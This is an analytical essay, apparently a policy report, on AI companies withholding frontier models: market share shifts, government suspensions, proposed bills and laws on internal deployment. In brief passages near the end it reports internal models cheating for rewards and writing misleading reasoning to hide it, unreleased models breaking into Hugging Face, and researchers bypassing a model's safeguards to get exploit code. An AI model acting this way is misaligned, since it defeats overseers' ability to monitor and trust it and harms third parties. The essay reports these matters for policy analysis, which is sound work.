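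Google's caution ended within weeks. It declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to speed AI products through its reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). It also told the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. On February 6, 2023, it announced a chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft planned to present a version of Bing with ChatGPT built in. Search Engine Land describes the announcement as rushed and notes that the AI answers Google showed in search didn't link to their sources, which caused some outrage.

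Google's delay in releasing a chatbot helped OpenAI become the best-known name in AI and a much more attractive investment. Fortune (2023) described Microsoft as "pouring billions of dollars into OpenAI" while Google was still deciding who could try its models. Google would surely have won some of the revenue OpenAI now earns if it had released a chatbot first, though nobody can say how much.

Google recovered anyway. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary by a technology investor, lists Gemini with GPT and Claude as the leaders on the hardest work. Google's search business was still growing and very profitable in autumn 2026. A company without that income might not have survived a mistake of this size, or might have taken much longer to correct it.

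This case only partly supports the claim that withholding builds up rivals. Google wasn't trying to protect a lead. It held back the product but published much of the research on which ChatGPT depended, which is nearly the reverse of what a secretive leader would do. Google also didn't turn away paying customers who then went to OpenAI, and investors paid for OpenAI's early growth. Google's loss was that OpenAI discovered the market, since hardly anyone knew they wanted a chatbot until OpenAI offered one.

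### Where customers went in 2026

By 2026 the market existed, and many customers were moving to Chinese models while American AI companies were still selling access. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software developers to hundreds of competing models, counts the tokens each model handles. Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From February 8, 2026, their share was above 30% every week, peaking at 46%, according to 许's article for a Chinese financial news site, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. Minevich reports a new record of 58% by mid-July.

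The customers mostly talked about price. OpenRouter told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Chan and O'Brien (2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*) that he had switched to Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks and found it "snappier" than the more expensive Claude Fable.

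Low prices had not been enough to attract much more use before. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model that costs 90% less would get only about 15% more use. The study compared different models, so it can't predict what happens when a cheap model suddenly becomes good, which seems to be what changed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on one widely watched test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

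Token counts overstate the shift to open-weight models. According to Minevich, Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of the spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) estimates that open-weight models earn about 15% of the dollars spent on the platform, a third of their share of tokens. Free promotions also raised some Chinese models' totals, according to Dataconomy. Large companies have moved more slowly than start-ups. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found many of them experimenting with open-weight models, but describes the models as "far from the norm" in business.

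### How much of the shift came from restricted access?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later a US government order forced it to suspend access until early July. The interruption provides a rough test of what a developer loses when it stops selling. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked each company's share of OpenRouter's tokens during those weeks.

| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
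|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

(The zeros for Z.ai are too low, because the daily figures in the same analysis imply a share of between 1% and 2%.)

According to the analysis, Z.ai took Anthropic's customers. But Z.ai may have taken most of its new traffic from the other Chinese companies, which lost 8.5 points after the week of the suspension, while Anthropic lost 3.1. Z.ai had also launched GLM-5.2 on June 16, which would have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

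The three American companies' combined share fell by 2.9 points, from 32.3% to 29.4%. By Minevich's figures, American models fell from about 70% of OpenRouter's traffic to about 30% over the year to August. Even if the suspension caused the whole June decline, it would explain less than a tenth of that shift. The timing also suggests that price was a cause. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese models had led American ones for 24 straight weeks by October 11, which means their lead began around the start of May, well before the suspension. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also links the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs.

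This is a test of withholding only the best model for a few weeks, because Anthropic kept selling its older ones. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and did not yet depend on it. If Anthropic had withdrawn everything, all its customers would have needed another supplier. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models. The other applications would have had to switch to a replacement immediately, and many might have stayed with it.

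### What rivals would gain from an exit

If Anthropic's customers moved all the work behind its $80 billion of annual revenue to models costing 60% to 90% less, the new suppliers would receive $8 billion to $32 billion a year. Even the lower figure is about eight times what MiniMax and Z.ai together were spending per year in 2025. The suppliers would have to pay for the compute to serve those customers, but they could spend the rest on research.

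Most of Anthropic's lost revenue would probably go to OpenAI and Google, because customers still paying its prices in autumn 2026 had already decided against cheap Chinese models. A leader that stopped selling would therefore help its closest rivals most, which is especially damaging when its lead is only a few months.

Growth also attracts investors, who can provide much more money than customers do. Z.ai earned very little in 2025, but its market value was above HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) in June 2026, shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, according to a headline listed beside the article by 许. Selling new shares worth 1% of that would raise almost $1.3 billion.

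American companies came closer to abandoning the market for open-weight models. Meta's Llama was the leading family in 2023 and 2024. Meta then retreated, and Llama fell below 1% of OpenRouter's traffic, while Alibaba's Qwen passed a billion downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that among scientific papers that used a single model family, Chinese families made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. Downloads bring in no fees, but they lead engineers and researchers to build their tools around a company's models. Cursor, for example, chose a Chinese model as the base for its own.

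### Do staff leave?

People who build a system may also want others to use it. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who led the work on Meena, left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and bring them back. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Google restricted what its researchers could publish after ChatGPT's release, and that another group left because of this.

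SSI's experience suggests that a small company can keep most of its team together without a product, although its former chief executive left for Meta. A frontier developer has thousands of employees, and the many who work on products or sales would have little to do if it stopped selling. Its researchers might be happier to stay, since they would be among the few people allowed to use the best model. There is too little evidence to estimate how many employees would leave, but each one who did could take know-how to a rival.

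### What creates a rival?

A true monopolist has no competitor good enough to take over its customers. If it stops selling, it loses what it would have learned from them, but nobody else learns from them either. Refusing customers can end the monopoly, though, because it gives them a reason to pay for an alternative.

Boeing lost more than money when it put off selling its 247 airliner to TWA in 1932. The 247, then in development, was an all-metal aircraft that would cruise at least 50 miles an hour faster than any other airliner, and Boeing expected it to dominate the market. United Air Lines, which belonged to the same group of companies as Boeing, ordered the first 60. TWA, which competed with United on the route from Chicago to the West Coast, tried to buy some too, but Boeing wouldn't supply it until United had its 60.

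That August, Jack Frye of TWA sent five manufacturers a list of what he wanted in an airliner. Douglas, which had mostly built military aircraft, took the job. Rosenberg and colleagues note that Douglas worked from the 247's layout and improved on it. The DC-2 entered service in May 1934, less than a year after United was due to receive its first 247, and the larger DC-3 of 1936 became the standard airliner. HistoryNet argues that Boeing also erred by making the 247 too small and underpowered to make money, so Douglas might have won even if Boeing had sold to TWA. But TWA's letter gave Douglas a customer before it had an airliner to sell.

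Douglas could respond quickly because the methods it needed already existed. American government researchers had shown how streamlining and better engine covers made aircraft faster, and other companies had built all-metal aircraft. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which other builders enter a market once it becomes large enough, using "the available pool of technology".

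In AI, that pool includes published research and open-weight models. Anyone with enough money can also hire researchers and, where export controls allow it, buy chips. A developer only 18 months ahead would therefore be taking a risk if it turned away every customer, since some could wait that long for a substitute. TWA waited 21 months for one. A developer five years ahead would be safer, because few companies will pay now for a substitute they can't use for five years. It could reduce the risk further by selling an older model cheaply, which would give customers less reason to finance a new supplier.

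## How far do AI companies already hold back their best systems?

Since at least 2022, AI companies have sold older models while holding back better ones, usually for a few months at a time.

### From GPT-4 to Mythos

OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in March 2023. During that time, it launched ChatGPT with an older and weaker model on November 30, 2022. A few outsiders used GPT-4 before its official release without knowing it, because Microsoft's new Bing was already running an early version when it opened to testers in February. Microsoft confirmed this only in March.

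Companies have kept some other systems to themselves. Stix and colleagues mention TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests that Meta used only on Facebook and Instagram. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own confidential data and gives only to its engineers. Delaney and Acharya also noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had a model good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months.

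Anthropic restricted a finished model more openly in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Claude Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, and was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks but announced no plan to sell it to everyone. It had never published such a document for a model that wasn't on sale.

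Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free credits. It reported that the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

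In June, Anthropic released a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, to ordinary customers. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a user guide, covers the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 has been on general sale since September 1, at 40% of Mythos Preview's price. It refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences, or passes them to a Claude Opus model. Mythos 5.1 answers more of these requests, but only vetted organisations can use it.

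OpenAI has also limited some releases to vetted users. It unveiled its speech system, Voice Engine, in early 2024 but let only a small group of partners try it. In April 2026, a week after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI gave approved security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests about hacking.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the Riemann proof

Google announced a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (September 2026). It has more than 650 partners, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a German news article. The partners include governments, large technology platforms, and companies in health care, energy, telecommunications and finance. Applicants undergo a background check. Only their security staff may use the models, and they must log what they do and may not share their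 access.

On October 28 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and offered it only to some of these cyber defenders. The model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading index of AI ability, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026), but for 13 days hardly anyone could buy it. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

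Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day. Mills points out, as does Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, that Anthropic had not released the model, so customers couldn't have used it.

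Anthropic may have had that model for months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 10, 2026) describes an "unreleased research version of Claude" that made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these points behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

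### How large is the gap?

The gap between internal and public systems is the time from when a company can first use a model to when the public can use one that is equally good. Companies rarely announce when they start using a model internally, so most of the dates below are for the earliest public evidence of that use.

| Model | In use internally by | On general sale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's equal of ChatGPT | May 2022 | March 2023 | About 10 months |
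| GPT-4 | September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | At least 2 months |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | November 2026 | 2 weeks to 3.5 months |
| Claude used for the Riemann proof | August 2026 | Not by November 24 | At least 3.5 months |

Each row involves some guesswork. The 2022 date for Anthropic is one employee's recollection. The Mythos row assumes that Fable 5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview. For Carbon, the lower figure counts only the days when selected defenders had it. The upper figure counts from late July, when 9to5Google (2026) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company was still training Gemini 4.

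The last row depends on whether the Claude that found the proof was the same model as the Claude of August. Alpöge began working on the proof in early October, so if a newer model did all of it, the gap was at least seven weeks. In August Anthropic also had an internal model stronger than Mythos that it did not intend to release, and outsiders don't know whether Alpöge used that internal model.

Three or four months is a reasonable guess for Anthropic's gap in autumn 2026, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. We only know of cases in which a company had a reason to disclose an unreleased model, so longer gaps may have gone unnoticed.

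The gap also changes from week to week. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one a month later. For the month before each release, the public is three months behind, and for the other two months it isn't behind at all. The average gap is one month, the same as the delay. Mills's sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, may have been speaking when the gap was unusually wide.

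### Why do companies hold models back?

Companies usually cite safety as the reason for delaying a release, but a delay also saves chips, gives rivals less to copy and gives the company's own staff a better tool than anyone else has. Clues to the motive include who gets access, which abilities are missing, what the model costs, and what the company does with it in the meantime.

For Mythos Preview, the customers are good evidence of a safety motive. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the launch partners, and all three develop AI models of their own. A company that was mainly afraid of its rivals would hardly have invited Google. (The partners were using the model for defensive security work, so Google's AI researchers may never have touched it.)

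The choice of which abilities to restrict is also consistent with a motive of safety rather than competition. Fable 5.1 restricts help with hacking and the life sciences, where misuse could do great harm, but not ordinary programming, which would help a rival much more. Google DeepMind similarly says that the early access in its *Fairwind Program* is meant to give defenders a head start. About seven months before Glasswing began, Delaney and Acharya had suggested using the months before release as this kind of "adaptation buffer".

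InfoQ (2026) quotes sceptics who suspected the motive was publicity and compared Mythos Preview to GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, called it too dangerous to publish in full, and published it in full that November. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, but the danger can also be real. Mythos Preview's ability to find thousands of unknown flaws is a better reason for caution than GPT-2's ability to write plausible paragraphs.

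A shortage of compute may well have contributed to the restriction on Mythos Preview, even if it wasn't the main reason. Such a shortage should raise prices and tighten usage limits. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5.1 did later, so it may have been expensive to run. Anthropic was also so short of chips in 2026 that it rented billions of dollars' worth at short notice.

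A shortage of chips explains much less about Carbon. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google launched the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both prices due to double on December 1. Google would be unlikely to launch at half price if it had held the model back for lack of chips. It did, however, set daily limits on Carbon's use in Search. In July Pichai said that frontier development comes first when Google allocates its AI chips. That is good evidence that research has priority over customers, but he was talking about chips, not about withholding finished models.

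Companies show little sign of withholding models mainly to prevent copying. Distillers stayed away from Anthropic's restricted models, but that effect may not have been the purpose of the restriction. When Anthropic tried to stop distillation, it kept selling the models but hid and protected their reasoning.

A company is most likely to be withholding a system for commercial advantage when the system poses no obvious danger and the company uses it every day. TestGen-LLM and Gemini for Google both fit this description, although Google also has an ordinary reason not to sell a model trained on its confidential data. OpenAI's mathematics model and Anthropic's research version of Claude are harder to classify. Proving theorems is harmless, but a model that can do it may be equally good at breaking into computers. The clearest evidence of a commercial motive would be a company refusing to sell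 a frontier model that it had declared safe and had the chips to serve. None of these cases provides evidence that clear.

### The staff debate of November 2026

Safety concerns could lead companies to keep models in-house for much longer. Mills reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. They worry partly because more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers used to catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

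The employees disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. A middle proposal is to keep building frontier models but use them only inside the company. Several employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common each view is.

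OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the idea behind the proposal: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and it had already delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

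An incident in July 2026 supports Anthropic's objection. OpenAI models that had not been released broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still do damage while its developer is using it.

A company's internal use and training decisions can help show whether it is withholding a model for safety or for commercial advantage. A company that wants to beat its rivals would cut off customers but use the model as much as possible itself, while one worried about the model would also restrict its own use or delay building the next one. Anthropic's delay in training is evidence of concern, though it is a single case and rests on the company's word.

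### What does a delay buy?

The leakage equation can show what a company gains by releasing every model late. Take the earlier example, in which the leader moves at 1.00, the follower's own research runs at 0.80, and 4% of the gap leaks each month, half of it through sales. If the leader releases each model d months late, buyers can copy only what the leader could do d months ago. The gap G then changes each month by

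*1.00 − 0.80 − 0.02 × (G − d) − 0.02 × G*

and settles at 5 + d/2 months. Customers see only the released model, which is d months older, so its lead over the follower's model is 5 − d/2.

| Delay before each release | Leader's real lead | Lead of the model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | None |

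A three-month delay, roughly what Anthropic seems to have used in 2026, adds a month and a half to the lead in this example. The leader should lose little revenue, because its product is still ahead. With a ten-month delay, the leader gets as large a lead as if it had stopped selling without slowing its research, but customers no longer have a reason to prefer its product. The example uses invented numbers and has only one follower. A leader with another company close behind can't delay nearly as long. Anthropic, for example, lost first place on a leading index to Carbon in October.

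Delaying a model's public release doesn't prevent its theft, and may encourage it. Delaney and Acharya point out that a foreign government that wants to reach the frontier has to steal internal models, since public ones are already months old. Security has failed before. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and read about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

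### Selected customers, weaker versions and finished products

Selling only to selected customers prevents nearly all distillation, judging by Anthropic's experience with the Mythos models, but it also gives up nearly all the revenue. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised with Mythos Preview is less than 1% of what it earned from April to June. Google has a larger group of 650 Fairwind partners. If Anthropic sold only to that many customers, each would have to pay about $123 million a year to replace its $80 billion of annual revenue. A few banks might pay that much for a model that protects them from hackers, but most hospitals couldn't. A company can afford this kind of release only while it earns enough from other models.

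Selling a version with some abilities restricted has nearly the opposite effect. Most of Fable 5.1's customers never ask for help with hacking or dangerous biology, so Anthropic probably loses very little revenue by refusing. Rivals can still copy the model's programming and general reasoning, which they want most. The restriction does give the restricted abilities some protection, and Zhipu gave up trying to distill Fable's hacking skills. A company could protect more by selling a smaller model that is worse at everything, but customers would get less too.

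Mills reports that companies could also keep their best models internal and sell products for business, science or mathematics that use them. Some see this as a solution to the safety problem. OpenAI's arrangement with Bing was an early version of this, because people who chatted with Bing in February 2023 used GPT-4 but could not buy access to it. They could still read and copy its answers.

Revenue from finished products is hard to estimate. Without usage-based charges, which make up 79% of its revenue, Anthropic would have about $17 billion a year from subscriptions and other sources. It would probably keep more, since some of those charges are for its own products. But selling only finished products, such as coding assistants and chatbots, would do little to prevent copying.

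Publishing a proof or selling a new drug reveals much less about how a model works than selling access to it does. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics, according to Häggström. Mills reports that an unreleased model helped produce hundreds of solutions. Rivals could read the results but couldn't query the model. The results may still be useful to them. Williams notes that Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A rival could use it to train a model to prove theorems. Proofs also bring in hardly any money, and drugs take years to earn any.

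### Can a leader live without selling its best model?

The strongest evidence that a technology leader can stop selling access and stay ahead, at least for a short time, comes from the spring of 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners from April, and Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days before the end of June. Nearly all of the company's revenue that quarter therefore came from weaker models, yet revenue more than doubled, to $11.6 billion. This counts against the claim that a commercial developer has to sell its best system to pay for the next one.

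But those weaker models were as good as almost anything else on the market. Customers who wanted something like Mythos Preview couldn't buy it from another company. The market was also growing so fast that even a mediocre quarter would have looked good. If a rival had put an equally strong model on general sale in April, Anthropic would have had to choose between releasing its own and losing customers.

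None of these cases shows what happens when a company sells nothing. OpenAI offered ChatGPT while it held back GPT-4, Anthropic offered its Opus models, and Google had opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone two weeks before it announced Carbon. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, but outsiders can't tell how good its models are.

The research version of Claude could become a better test. In November 2026, Anthropic could keep it in-house with little loss of revenue because no competitor was selling a model known to match it. If OpenAI or Google starts selling a comparable model and Anthropic still doesn't release its own, Anthropic's revenue will show how long customers will keep paying for a weaker model.

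## Do governments push developers to release or to hold back?

Governments sometimes influence how long developers hold a model back. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. Most government rules on models apply when a company releases one, so they make selling access more expensive but don't restrict in-house use. A few newer laws also cover systems that a company never releases.

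### Three models in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later, it received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic ended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

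The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 protected hardly anyone. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test on the models still on sale.

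The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company that sells nothing could receive the same order, and might be badly hurt if it lasted long, because AI laboratories recruit researchers from all over the world. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

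Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would start with 20 partners, and that Altman had told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

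| Model | What the government did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals, so Anthropic withdrew the model | 19 days, June 12 to July 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same order | 14 days for some US organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to begin with approved partners | 13 days, June 26 to July 9 |

Anthropic had to obey an order, while OpenAI agreed to a request. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2 had asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a new model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official pointed out that the same order rules out compulsory licensing, and said that companies alone decide when to release. But it is hard to call OpenAI's agreement a free choice, because OpenAI had just watched the government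 take two of its rival's models off the market and said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach.

### What the delays cost

Investors and executives reacted badly. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the delays were "hugely bearish" for AI companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States was abandoning its strategy for beating China. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, also criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a CyberScoop article.

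The lasting damage to Anthropic seems small, since its revenue kept growing and its share sale in November was larger than planned. But as part of the agreement that ended the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute for government research.

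Altman said that OpenAI also made "many changes" to its model after talking to officials, whose technical ability he called "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This suggests the review had some benefit despite the two-week delay. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week GPT-5.6 went on sale.

A regular review would matter more than one interruption. In the earlier example of delayed releases, a 30-day government review before every release would add half a month to the leader's real lead and cut half a month from the lead of its model on sale. Regular reviews would therefore help a leader that cares about research and hurt one that depends on customers, especially if its rivals are in China and don't have to wait.

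### Bills before Congress

None of the federal proposals described here was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, turning the informal practice of June into a licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

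The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

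These bills would push a leader in different directions. If a company needs a licence only to release a model, it can avoid the process by keeping the model for its own researchers. Under the SAFE AI Act it would gain much less from doing so, since the government could still test the model and restrict the internal use that makes withholding attractive. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, whose office announced it jointly with those of two Democrats (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and a short race might be over by then.

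An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, shows the problem with rules that depend on release. It would ban developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part in government evaluations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update. That minimum is less than half a percent of what Anthropic was earning each day by late October, so the ban would matter far more than the fine. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a developer that used its model only in-house. That developer would still have to hand over code and data on request.

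Rep. Whitesides's office describes a more modest bill that would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The government would at least learn more about what happens inside companies.

Other drafts would add new rules but also weaken existing ones. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Those state laws contain most of the American rules on internal use.

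Anthropic says it wants a fair legal process for blocking unsafe releases. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill the company circulated among lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

All the bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

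### What the law requires for systems used in-house

Stix and colleagues reviewed existing and proposed laws in April 2025 and found that governance of internal deployment seemed to be missing. Some wording in the EU's AI Act and in American bills could be interpreted to cover it, but lawmakers had mostly written with products in mind. Since then, California and New York have passed laws that explicitly mention internal use.

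| Law | Date of application | What it requires for in-house use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A published safety framework that covers internal use, and regular confidential risk summaries | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus registration every two years | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | A general safety framework, if the Act covers the system at all | Depends on the incident |

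Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to assess the risk that a model used in-house could evade human oversight, and to send the state a summary every three months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds several weaknesses in these duties. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. The state receives a summary instead of the test results and cannot independently check it.

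SB 53 has another weakness that matters more for a developer that stops selling. A company that lives on investors' money and keeps its work private can avoid the duty to send summaries, which applies only to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing and is probably exempt, however powerful its model may be. Anthropic would also drop below the threshold after a full year without sales, unless regulators counted the interest on its reserves, but it would still have to report serious incidents. Alphabet and Meta would remain covered because of their advertising revenue.

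Whether the EU's AI Act covers systems used only in-house depends on how courts read a few definitions. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include an AI system that does research in-house. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify as scientific research. No court has tested this reading. The most detailed safety reports become due only when a company places a model on the market, so European regulators would learn much less about a model used only in-house. An American company that used its system only in the United States and sold nothing in Europe might avoid the Act altogether.

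An assessment can also go out of date before the company has to report any change. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools almost every day in February. Each change is too small to report under the company's own criteria, but by March the model can do far more than the one it assessed. Customers normally prevent this by demanding stable versions, and each new version gives regulators an obvious time to check, but in-house users can put up with constant change.

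Regulators may also need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. The Senate's 2025 proposal would let them demand a model's code, training data and parameters, but only from a company they already suspected of having such a model. New York's registration rule partly solves this problem, since the state learns which companies to watch, though not what they have built.

### What outsiders stop seeing

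The Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for such weaknesses. The flaw was minor, but it shows how quickly many users can find what a small group of testers missed. A company that doesn't sell access to its system loses that help, and the public doesn't get the chance to learn what the system does wrong.

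In-house systems may need this scrutiny more than products do. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. An in-house model may also be allowed to edit the company's code or start training runs, permissions that no customer's chatbot would get.

Developers can let outsiders examine their work without selling access. Anthropic published a long account of Mythos Preview and let METR study its internal research data, but it chose what the public could read. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These audits could replace much of what customers provide if the auditors may test unreleased models and publish their findings. Existing rules mostly require less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says governments increasingly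 agree that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, but a framework describes a company's general plans for its models and needn't reveal that a particular model exists.

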